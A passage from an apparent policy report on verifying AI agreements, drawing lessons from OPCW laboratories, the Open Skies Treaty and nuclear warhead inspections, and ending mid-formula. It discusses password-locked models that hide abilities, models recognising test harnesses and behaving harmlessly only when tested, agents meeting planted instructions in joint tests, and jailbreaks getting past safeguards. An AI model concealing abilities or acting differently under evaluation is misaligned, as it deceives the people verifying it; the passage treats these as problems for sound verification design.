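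The international body's own employees would still need enough skill to supervise the specialists lent by governments. An official from Singapore could refuse to sign a report she did not understand, but she would find it much harder to notice that an American specialist had left out the one test prompt that elicits dangerous behavior from an American model.

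## National defence laboratories that test samples for the chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW employs its own inspectors, but it relies on national laboratories to analyse the samples of soil, debris and blood they collect. Most of these laboratories do military research, and some belong to governments that accuse each other of using chemical weapons. This arrangement is the closest existing parallel to having the American, British and Chinese evaluators test models for an international verifier.

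### Rival laboratories on one list

In March 2026 the network for environmental samples, such as soil and water, had 29 laboratories in 24 countries (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). Britain's is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down. The United States has an army laboratory and Lawrence Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons. China has its Research Institute of Chemical Defence and a laboratory at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Iran, India and Pakistan also have defence laboratories in the network.

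One of Russia's two laboratories belongs to the defence ministry and the other to the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology. Britain's representative to the OPCW said that a branch of that institute led the Soviet work on Novichoks, a family of nerve agents (Wilson, 2018, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). The institute's laboratory is still on the list because the OPCW judges laboratories on their quality standards and test results, not on what their parent institutes have done.

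### How a laboratory earns its place

A laboratory first needs accreditation from a recognised outside body, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It must also have taken part in at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests, and its three latest ratings must be all As, or two As and a B. After that it must normally take a test every year. If it gets a single C, the OPCW will suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case will stop sending it real samples.

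In a proficiency test, laboratories analyse samples whose contents only the organisers know. For the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory helped prepare samples containing seven chemicals. The chemicals included thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas, and triethanolamine, which is also an ingredient in cosmetics. Laboratories have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to a Porton Down scientist quoted in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The table gives the results from OPCW (2026).

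| Rating | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Fewer than six, but more than the laboratory missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

Both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones, Iran's, Porton Down and Lawrence Livermore got As. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because it supplied too little data to support any of them.

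A Spanish laboratory reviewed the results. The participants then discussed the preliminary marks with OPCW staff and had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted them. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

The marks do not seem to favour the West. In one of the 2023 tests, Porton Down and Lawrence Livermore got Bs while the Chinese and Russian laboratories got As. Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The OPCW does not name them in its list, but the ratings suggest that they are in India and three American allies, Japan, Poland and Romania.

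However, proficiency tests measure skill, and a laboratory that knows it is being tested has a reason to do its best. It could get an A on every test and still lie about a real sample. The OPCW guards against that mainly through how it handles samples.

### From the inspection site to the report

According to the OPCW, an inspection team divides a sample into eight portions. It gives one to the inspected state, analyses two on site and keeps five in case outside laboratories need them. The state can have its own portion tested if it doubts the result. The inspectors seal the containers and record everyone who handles them (the chain of custody) so that nobody can swap or contaminate a sample unnoticed.

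The OPCW's own laboratory, in the Netherlands, prepares the samples for shipment. Its chemists label them with codes that do not reveal where they came from, and add control samples. One control is a blank, which contains the same sort of soil or water but no relevant chemical. Another is a decoy, to which the chemists have added a chemical themselves. A laboratory that reports a nerve agent in the blank has either contaminated it or made up the finding, and one that misses the chemical in the decoy may have missed others.

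The OPCW's director general chooses at least two laboratories to analyse each sample and does not tell member states which ones. The laboratories sign confidentiality agreements (OPCW, *Designated Laboratories*) and send their results to the OPCW's staff, who compare them and write the report.

A laboratory that wanted to hide a nerve agent would have to expect a second laboratory, unknown to it, to find the agent. If the two disagreed, the OPCW could send a spare portion of the sample to a third. The laboratory's staff would still be loyal to their own government, but they could not do much to skew the results in its favour without being caught.

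The OPCW keeps its choice of laboratories secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has relied on rivals in this way. Russian and Chinese laboratories are eligible, but there is no public record of whether they have tested samples in the most disputed cases.

### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Porton Down identified the agent as a Novichok, and Britain blamed Russia. Porton Down was a designated laboratory with a good record, but it belonged to the accuser, so Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

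OPCW experts took blood from the Skripals and from a police officer who had also fallen ill, after checking all three people's identities against official photographs. They collected their own environmental samples. To check Porton Down's analysis, they also asked for portions of the samples the British authorities had taken, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018).

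The samples reached the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes how staff divided them in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each. Two laboratories received the environmental samples and two others received the blood samples. All four found the nerve agent that Britain had named, and it was almost free of impurities.

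The codes on the samples probably did little to hide their origin, because any chemist who found a Novichok that spring would have guessed where the sample came from. If one of the four laboratories had been Russian, the OPCW would have had little protection against a false report beyond the other laboratories' results and the spare portions of the samples.

On 14 April Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had also found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people by confusing them, in the samples. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reported that Russia wanted to know why the OPCW had left this out. Lavrov said that NATO countries had held BZ and the Soviet Union had not, but The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* points out that the Soviet Union had its own variant.

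Four days later, the OPCW's director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory. He said that two of the designated laboratories had found and reported it, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. If he was right, Lavrov had presented a successful quality check as evidence of a cover-up. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical.

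Secrecy made the claim harder to rebut. The Spiez laboratory said its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW does not show member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Member states could read the OPCW's own classified report, which Üzümcü said covered the control sample, but the public could not check his statement.

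Lavrov said his information came confidentially from Spiez. Dutch authorities later said the Russian intelligence officers they had caught near the OPCW's headquarters that April had planned to travel on to Spiez. A network of laboratories gives spies more targets than a single laboratory would.

### Agreement on the chemical and dispute over the culprit

Wilson acknowledged that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory that made the nerve agent. Britain based its case against Russia on other evidence, including intelligence about a secret Russian programme, earlier killings of President Putin's critics, and Skripal's past as a spy.

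In *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov and Rybalchenko, 2018), a Russian defence ministry chemist replied that foreign books had published the formulas of Novichoks, and that any modern laboratory with suitable equipment and staff could make them. He concluded that no chemical marker could definitively show which country had made this one. His point about the limits of chemistry was reasonable, but it did not address Britain's other evidence.

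Russia also said it would recognise an investigation's findings only if Russians took part. It proposed a multinational team of experts, including some from the states concerned, but the OPCW's executive council voted the proposal down. Russia complained, with some justification, that other countries could see the report only with Britain's consent, because the OPCW was providing technical assistance to Britain. Britain agreed to release the report, but an AI agreement should not let the accuser decide whether other countries see the findings.

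Police later identified suspects more through detective work than through chemistry. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians on the basis of travel records, camera footage and traces of Novichok from a London hotel room. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised the attack, which Russia denies.

An AI verifier would have the same limit. Testers might all agree that a model found on a criminal's server can attack a power grid, but be unable to determine who trained it or whether a government knew about it.

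### Designation as a badge

A laboratory's standing with the OPCW is also useful to its own government. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2024), Russia accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and called the defence ministry laboratory that did the analysis "OPCW-certified". The Russian Federation's *Preparation for the use of toxic chemicals by special services of Ukraine* (2025) relied on the same laboratory. But the OPCW had not chosen that laboratory for the work, and no second laboratory had checked its results for the OPCW.

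According to TASS, the OPCW's staff objected that they had not authorised the analysis. A Russian diplomat replied that the laboratory had acted in a national capacity but was still designated by the OPCW. Because both statements are true, this kind of misuse is hard to stop.

The letter also said that Russian military laboratories can often identify the country that made a chemical. In the Salisbury case, Russia had argued that this was impossible. The two claims concern different chemicals and could both be correct, but each served Russia's interests at the time.

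The American center or a Chinese evaluator could exploit international accreditation in the same way. For example, a commerce secretary could describe a national report on a Chinese model as the work of an internationally accredited laboratory. The accrediting body could require each evaluator to cite its accreditation only for work the body had assigned, and suspend any that broke the rule.

### The IAEA's laboratories

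The IAEA does more of its own analysis than the chemical weapons inspectorate does. It has this done at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but also uses a network of national laboratories, including American, Russian and Chinese ones. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces at nuclear sites with cotton cloths. Staff at Seibersdorf give the cloths code numbers and send them to the laboratories, which look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

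Accurate measurements can still mislead when laboratories cannot tell where the material came from. In 2003 the IAEA found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran said had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The laboratories had measured the particles correctly but could not determine their origin until Pakistan supplied centrifuge parts for comparison in 2005. The results mostly supported Iran's explanation.

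### Which safeguards would work for AI

A tester who spends a day with an AI model can often guess who made it from its style, its refusals or what it says about Taiwan. Removing the model's name would therefore conceal its origin less well than a code conceals the origin of most soil samples. But the OPCW's system does not depend on codes alone, as the Salisbury case shows.

A more basic difference is that a nerve agent has a fixed structure, while a model's score depends on the test harness and on how hard the testers try. If two chemists disagree about whether a sample contains a Novichok, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but two AI evaluators may both test a model correctly and still get different scores.

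Proficiency tests would still work, and they could measure effort as well as skill. Since 2024 researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which act like weaker models unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. An international body could hide an ability in some models but not others, and ask each evaluator to identify which ones have it. As with the Hungarian laboratory, an evaluator should get no credit for a right answer that its records don't support. The body would need new models for every test, and planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

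Similar models could serve as decoys during a real inspection. The developer could prepare several copies of its model and plant abilities in some of them, as instructed by the international body. The testers might recognise the developer, but they would not know which copies had been altered. An evaluator that tested the whole set leniently would miss the planted abilities.

Duplicate analysis is also worth keeping, but the results should be combined differently. Suppose two evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of finding a dangerous ability. At least one will find it 91% of the time, but both will find it only 49% of the time. A verifier that required both to agree, as is sensible with chemicals, would miss about half of the dangerous models. It should instead accept one evaluator's success if others can replay the record and confirm that the model did the task.

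Giving several laboratories copies of an AI model is easier in one way than dividing a chemical sample, since every copy is identical, but it is far riskier. A foreign laboratory that received the model's weights would have the model itself, while a few grams of contaminated soil would not give it a weapons programme. The evaluators would have to send their tests to the model instead of receiving a copy.

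The OPCW's number of laboratories would be the hardest feature for an AI verifier to reproduce. In a new dispute between Britain and Russia, the OPCW could exclude both countries' laboratories and the four suspended ones and still have 22 to choose from. An AI verifier that excluded the American and Chinese evaluators would lose several of the few bodies able to do the work, and might have to rely mainly on AISI, which Beijing would regard as an American ally.

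## Shared aircraft, sensors and photographs under the Open Skies Treaty

When two rivals cannot find a laboratory that both accept, they can gather the evidence together. The United States, Russia and most European countries did this for almost two decades under the Open Skies Treaty, which let each member fly unarmed aircraft over the others and photograph their territory. The crews worked for their own governments, many of them as military officers, so neither they nor their chain of command was neutral. The members still accepted the photographs because both sides had checked the camera, flown together and taken home the same pictures.

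President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955. The Soviet Union refused because it considered the flights espionage and thought the United States had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989. Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, and it came into force in January 2002. By 2019, its 34 members had carried out more than 1,500 flights, according to The Fulcrum.

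### From quota to flight plan

The Government of Canada's official copy of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) regulates a mission almost hour by hour. The number of flights that each member had to accept every year was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. No member could make more flights than it had to accept. Any two members had equal rights to fly over each other, but the Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that the United States flew over Russia more often than Russia flew over the United States.

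The observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived and tell all the other members at the same time. It named each team member, who had to be on a list of up to 400 people. The observed state had already examined this list and had the right to reject anyone on it. The team had 96 hours after arriving to complete the flight.

The observing state could bring its own aircraft unless the observed state insisted on supplying one. The drafters understood that each side would worry about the other's equipment for a different reason, so the camera rules depended on who supplied the aircraft. The observing state's cameras could be no better than the treaty's limits, while the observed state's had to be as good as the limits allowed, since it would otherwise have had a reason to supply poor ones.

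The observed state could then send up to ten inspectors aboard the foreign aircraft for eight hours, according to the treaty's annexes, published by the American non-profit NTI. The inspectors could use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe for looking into closed spaces. They checked that the cameras were the approved ones and that the aircraft carried nothing else that could collect information. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting electronic signals, the kind of equipment American technicians reportedly hid in UNSCOM's radio relays in Iraq. The flight could not go ahead until the observed state had signed the inspection report.

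The observing team also handed over its proposed route at least 24 hours before take-off. The route could pass over any point in the country, including military bases. The host had four hours to accept it or propose changes, for instance because of bad weather, but could not use the changes to put a place off limits. The aircraft could not circle over a single point. A host therefore knew at least three days ahead that a flight was coming but might learn its route only a day ahead, which was enough time to move a few vehicles indoors but not to hide an airbase.

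### Mixed crews and shared film

If the aircraft belonged to the observing state, the host put at least two monitors and an interpreter on board. On larger aircraft, it added a monitor at each sensor operator's station. The monitors could walk around the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and note when each camera was running. If the aircraft belonged to the host, the observing state's team could direct the cameras or operate them themselves.

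Under the original rules, the cameras used black-and-white film, and every frame carried a number and the time. Nobody could transmit pictures from the aircraft in flight. Afterwards, both sides watched as the film was sealed in containers. The side developing the film had to admit up to two officials from the other side, who could bring thermometers, stopwatches and chemical tests. A test strip with 21 shades of grey went through the machine first to check that it was working properly, because someone could have ruined a picture by developing it badly, without visibly tampering with it.

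When an aircraft carried duplicate cameras and produced two original negatives, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep. Spoiling one negative was pointless, because the other side could pick the good one. If there was only one negative, the observing state kept it and the host received a copy made directly from it. Any other member could buy copies from any flight. Within a week of leaving, the observing state also sent all members a mission report signed by both sides.

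### Certifying a camera

The treaty permitted four kinds of sensor and limited the resolution of each, meaning the smallest distance between two objects at which the image still shows them as separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for ordinary and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but cannot read the markings on either.

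Before a new type of aircraft could make observation flights, its owner had to give the other members 60 days' notice and invite them to examine it. Up to 40 foreign experts could come, with no more than four from any one country. They inspected the cameras on the ground, then watched them photograph calibration targets from the air. These targets were groups of black and white bars of different widths. The experts looked for the narrowest bar they could make out on the developed negative, and its width was the camera's resolution at the height flown.

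A camera captures less detail the higher it flies, roughly in proportion to its height. Leaving aside a correction for contrast, the lowest height at which the owner could use it was therefore

minimum height = test height × 30 cm / measured resolution

A camera that could pick out 20-centimetre bars from 2,000 metres would have to stay above 3,000 metres, and a sharper camera would have to fly higher.

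The owner could not use an aircraft unless all the experts who attended its certification agreed on the report. Members that did not attend could not object afterwards. Before a mission, the host could also ask for a demonstration flight over calibration targets, in case someone had changed the camera since its certification. If the pictures were too sharp, the host could propose a greater minimum height or forbid the mission.

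The limit reassured the observed state because it held whatever the visitors intended. A Russian general could work out beforehand what a photograph of his base would show, and Russian experts could measure the camera. Members could use only sensors commercially available to all of them, so he had little reason to worry about secret technology. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the parties had fixed in advance how much an inspection would reveal.

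### Disputes over access and cameras

The worst arguments were about where the aircraft could fly. *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019), testimony to Congress by a specialist at its research service, describes several. In one, Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, although the treaty allowed 5,500. It reportedly did so because a Polish flight lingered there in 2014 and disrupted airline traffic. The limit broke the treaty's rules, but other countries could still fly over Kaliningrad and observe the forces there.

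Russia also banned flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty required aircraft to stay at least ten kilometres from the borders of countries that were not members. Russia regarded the two regions as independent countries that had not joined, while the United States and others regarded them as part of Georgia, which was a member. Georgia in turn suspended Russian flights over its territory. The United States responded to Russia's various restrictions by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian crews.

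Another dispute concerned digital cameras. Russia replaced film before the United States did, and used digital cameras over Europe from 2014. In 2016 it asked to fit them to its Tu-154 aircraft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States refused to approve the new cameras in 2018, then approved them later that year. Some American officials feared that the cameras would help Russia make up for its weaker satellites. Woolf doubted that they created new risks, because they used commercial technology and had to meet the same limits as film. The American aircraft were nearly 60 years old and still used film, and in 2017 the United States completed only 64% of its planned flights over Russia. Some of the American resentment probably came from having worse equipment under the same rules.

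In May 2020 Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which it did that November. According to The Moscow Times' *What Is the Open Skies Treaty and Why Is US Quitting*, he said Russia appeared to be using the photographs to help it target critical infrastructure with precision weapons. He also complained that Russia prevented American flights over Kaliningrad, a claim that seems to overstate the restriction Woolf described.

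Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021. Its concern was reasonable, since most of them were American allies and a photograph is easy to copy. The other 32 countries stayed. The United States and Russia, the two that left, needed the treaty least because they had the best satellites, as King pointed out in *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty*.

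### Reliable photographs and distrustful governments

In the disputes that Woolf describes, governments argued about routes, cameras and what their rivals did with the pictures, but apparently not about whether the pictures were real. Woolf quotes an analyst who said all members knew "when, where and how every single picture is taken, and that it is unaltered." A commercial satellite company or a government showing its own satellite pictures could not offer the same assurance.

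Open Skies flights were useful in a crisis. In 2014 the United States and its partners flew along Ukraine's border to look for Russian troops on the other side. They flew over Ukraine again in December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian ships near the Kerch Strait. But the photographs did not make Russia less aggressive, and each government decided for itself what they showed. Joint AI testing could likewise produce a record that Washington and Beijing both accept while still disagreeing about whether it shows a violation.

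The complaint that the flights served espionage is partly right. Photographing another country's bases is intelligence collection, even with permission. The treaty allowed the photographs to be used only for its own purposes, but nobody could monitor how analysts in Moscow used them. Admiral Charles Richard, who became head of US Strategic Command in 2019, told senators that taking part had a "counterintelligence cost". Pompeo's accusation about targeting may be true, but outsiders could not easily check it.

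Russia already had satellites, so it probably learned only a little more from the Open Skies flights than it could have learned without them. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1992, it worried about members without satellites and about photographs leaking to outsiders, not about Russia. The flights also differed from ordinary spying because the observed country knew what the other side had seen, which made it much easier to respond. When Russian aircraft flew over Washington and over Bedminster, New Jersey, where President Trump has a golf club, in 2017, American monitors had the right to be on board, and the US government could have its own copy of every picture.

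### A jointly inspected test harness

In an AI agreement, the test harness could take the place of the aircraft and its cameras. American and Chinese experts would inspect the software together, agree on what it could record, run it side by side and leave with identical logs.

| Open Skies | Joint AI test |
|---|---|
| Cameras available to every member | Published software, such as AISI's Inspect, that each side can study at home |
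| A limit on resolution | A list of what the log may contain and a cap on its size |
| Flights over calibration targets | Trial runs on models whose abilities both sides know |
| Inspection before the flight | A check that the installed software is the certified version |
| Monitors beside the sensor operators | Staff from both sides at each terminal |
| Two negatives | Two identical copies of the log |

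Some of these checks would be easier with software than with aircraft. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. Comparing hashes takes seconds and would show whether the installed harness was the certified one, although the parties would still have to inspect the computer running it. They could also compare hashes of their copies of the log to detect any later change to either copy.

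The treaty's rule about who supplies the aircraft would also be worth copying. If American testers brought the harness to a Chinese laboratory, China would worry that it secretly recorded too much. If the laboratory supplied it, the Americans would worry that its settings held the model back. The parties would therefore need to limit what the harness records and set a minimum for how well it gets models to perform. They could check that it meets this minimum by running it on models in which an international body had hidden known abilities.

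Setting the maximum would be harder, because no single number describes how much a log reveals. The log would have to include the tasks, the model's visible answers, the commands it ran and their results. It could leave out the weights, the model's internal calculations and the probability the model gave to each possible next word. These probabilities are sensitive because, in 2024, researchers used such data from commercial services to reconstruct part of a model.

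Even the permitted text would be valuable. If a model made ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and produced 200,000 tokens each time, the log would contain

100 × 10 × 200,000 = 200 million tokens

That is far less than the billions of tokens that American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting, but it might come from a better model that nobody outside the company could otherwise use. As with the digital cameras, equal access would help the side with weaker technology more. Selling copies to every member, as Open Skies allowed, would also be reckless if the log contained a working cyberattack.

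### Why AI models are harder to inspect than territory

Software changes much faster than cameras. Open Skies members received 60 days' notice of a certification, and Russia waited about two years for approval of its digital cameras on the Tu-154. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's newest model could be out of date before foreign experts finished inspecting the harness.

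Delays in approving new equipment would also do more harm in AI testing. An old camera photographs a new airbase as well as an old one, but an old harness may fail to bring out a new model's most dangerous abilities. Open Skies members approved new kinds of sensor only by consensus. Under the same rule for AI, a government could hide what its model can do by refusing to approve better testing software. The parties could reduce this problem by certifying only the part of the harness that records data and limits what leaves the room, since that part should rarely need to change. Testers could then update their prompts and tools freely, because the certified part would still stop them from taking out more information than agreed.

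Test questions also cannot be reused reliably, whereas an aircraft can photograph the same airfield every year. Once the host has its copy of the log, its developers can train the next model to fail those questions or refuse to answer them. A procedure based on the treaty's rule on flight plans could partly solve this. Open Skies members inspected a camera long before they knew where it would fly. AI testers could similarly certify the harness early, reveal the tasks only when a test began and retire them afterwards. At 100 tasks per test, a pool of 1,000 would last ten tests, so the testers would need a steady supply of new tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expensive.

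A model may also learn to recognise the harness, which would be easy if every inspection used the same published one. Some models already show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and a developer could train a model to behave harmlessly whenever it runs in the harness. Varying the prompts and simulated surroundings would help, which is another reason not to certify every part of the harness.

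The greatest difference is that inspectors could steal the model by copying its weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host would therefore have to keep the weights on its own computers and let the harness exchange only text with the model.

The parties could also cap the amount of data that leaves the room. At about four bytes per token, a log of 200 million tokens takes up 0.8 gigabytes, which would fit under a cap of one gigabyte per test. With that cap, dishonest inspectors would need about 1,000 tests to smuggle out the terabyte of weights, assuming they could not compress it. This cap is the closest equivalent to the 30-centimetre limit, because both sides can measure it and it works whatever the inspectors intend. But it would not protect secrets that fit in a few pages of text.

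An Open Skies crew could confirm from its navigation instruments that it was over Kaliningrad, but if the weights stay on the host's computers, testers have no similar way to check which model is answering their questions. If the host substituted a weaker model, a harness that worked correctly would record its answers just as accurately. The testers would need a way to confirm the model's identity without seeing its weights. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads, and have experimented with information barriers, devices that measure something secret and release only an agreed answer.

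## Trials of joint and confidential testing

Governments, nuclear laboratories and AI companies have tried several parts of such an inspection, though seldom with a rival. Evaluators from friendly governments have tested models together since 2024 and hidden little from each other. Nuclear inspectors, and more recently AI companies, have run trials in which each side kept something secret. Most of these trials worked, but at least one participant usually had to trust equipment or code it could not fully check.

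### The network's joint exercises

In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the international network's first joint test. They tested the academic knowledge of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, its tendency to invent facts and its ability in languages other than English. The second exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore, Japan and Britain led that exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

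The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. Britain led the part on hacking, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that part in detail.

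Singapore's institute gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were plain requests for help with a crime, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a planted instruction while it worked, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group consisted of careless requests, such as one to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the crime or did the harmless job safely. People who knew each language marked the records.

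The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 46% by about 8 points either way, so a small gap between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 33% and 57% is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model was safer in one language than in another.

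Some of the variation came from translation. The agents used simulated tools written in code, which failed when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. The markers also disagreed about what counted as safe. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some markers gave almost everything a pass or fail, while others used "not applicable" more often.

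AI judges did not settle these disagreements. One of the two judges disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, but they were usually more lenient, for example when an agent began a crime and then paused to ask a question.

If an agreement had required a pass rate of 50%, the larger model would have met it in some languages but not in others, and a different grader might have reversed some of those results. The network's members talked through their disagreements, which was easier because a bad score would not hurt any member's government. American and Chinese testers would have much more at stake if they disagreed over whether an agent had "partly" carried out an attack.

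Singapore also ran almost all of the tests in this part, so the exercise is better evidence about translating and marking than about whether separate laboratories get the same results. South Korea ran some tests of its own, varying the larger model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It tried eleven temperatures with five runs at each and found no significant difference, so there may be a few settings that rival testers do not need to argue about.

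### American and British tests before release

The American and British evaluators have also tested models together before release. NIST lists two such tests, both from late 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, and the two then published their findings side by side.

The American and British evaluators agreed that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the Claude safeguards they tested. Their results differed on whether o1 was better at hacking than other models. The Americans used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models they tried solved 35%. The British used 47 challenges, some of them private. On those at apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best of the other models solved 46%.

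The two institutes used different challenges and compared o1 with different models, and neither had a reason to mislead the other. But if Chinese testers had produced one of these results and American testers the other, each government would probably have suspected cheating. Rivals would first need to run some identical tests to learn how much the results of two honest teams can differ.

### How an information barrier works

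The network's members could show each other the full record of a test, but nuclear inspectors usually cannot. In July 1989, scientists from a private American group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, placed a radiation detector on a missile launch tube aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea and detected the warhead inside. But a full reading of a warhead's radiation can reveal something about its materials and design, so few governments would allow such readings routinely.

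An information barrier takes a reading from an object, compares it with a standard that both sides have agreed on, and shows only whether the object meets the standard. Norway and Britain built one with a radiation detector and an electronic unit. The unit shows a green light if the container holds the declared material and a red light if it holds too little or none, then deletes the reading.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons while the metal was still in its secret shapes. The devices would show, for example, whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether there was more than an agreed amount. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists measured a real weapon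 component in front of Russian visitors, who saw the results only as coloured lights.

The Trilateral Initiative was a rare trial between rivals, and it made good technical progress. But the partners ended it in 2002, and neither the United States nor Russia ever submitted secret weapons parts to the inspections the partners had designed. They had also not fully settled who should build the equipment. A Russian laboratory built one of the prototypes, which eased Russian fears of a leak but left the International Atomic Energy Agency to work out whether it could trust the device's indicator lights.

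### The British and Norwegian inspections

Britain and Norway rehearsed a whole inspection in June 2009 (Norway and the United Kingdom 2010). They swapped roles so that the Norwegians would not learn anything about British weapons. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt.

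The inspectors handed over their phones and watches. They took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts read afterwards. Inside the secure area, the hosts supplied all the equipment and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors covered the hosts' seals in glue mixed with glitter to make the seals hard to replace, and later compared photographs of the random pattern.

The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and it confirmed the material each time. They reported high confidence that the same object had gone through the whole process. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Nobody checked whether the hosts had tampered with the equipment they supplied.

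The inspectors also could not prove that the object had originally been an Odin bomb. Norway and Britain call this the "initialisation problem", and the exercise did not solve it. AI testers face a similar problem if a developer gives them one model and privately uses another.

In December 2010, Britain hosted another trial with Norway at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and this time the inspection went badly. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. They gave the Norwegians no building plans and would not explain how the bomb's container was made. The inspectors therefore could not tell whether the hosts might be able to fool the detector, and they left unsure how the site's operations fitted together. Britain and Norway were as friendly as before,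 so the trial shows that a host's caution can make an inspection nearly useless even without distrust.

An American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants' confidence was easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

Norway and Britain kept improving their barrier. They tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and on standard samples in 2014, to see how often it gave a wrong answer. They still described it as a research tool, not something inspectors could use.

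### Who checks the device last

The remaining difficulty has more to do with trust than with physics. The host and the inspector each want to be the last to examine the device before the measurement, the host to be sure that the barrier leaks nothing and the inspector to be sure that the green light is genuine.

Norway and Britain partly solved this problem by building the device from parts that are easy to swap. The inspectors could ask for a spare part at random and take the original away to examine. If the host supplied ten identical parts and had rigged one, the inspectors would have only a one in ten chance of choosing it for the measurement. If the host had rigged several, the inspectors would have a good chance of taking one away to examine, but they would still have to recognise the tampering.

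Unfortunately, after the measurement the inspectors could not examine the part that had processed the data and determined the colour of the light, because it might still hold secrets. They could examine every other part.

### A comparison without a secret reading

In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton University and its plasma physics laboratory demonstrated a way to avoid taking the secret reading. Their method compares an object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into gel-filled detectors, where the neutrons make tiny bubbles. The detectors have no electronics that either side could rig.

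Suppose a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make about c bubbles in a particular detector. Before the test, the host secretly puts N − c bubbles into that detector. After the test, the detector contains

(N − c) + c = N

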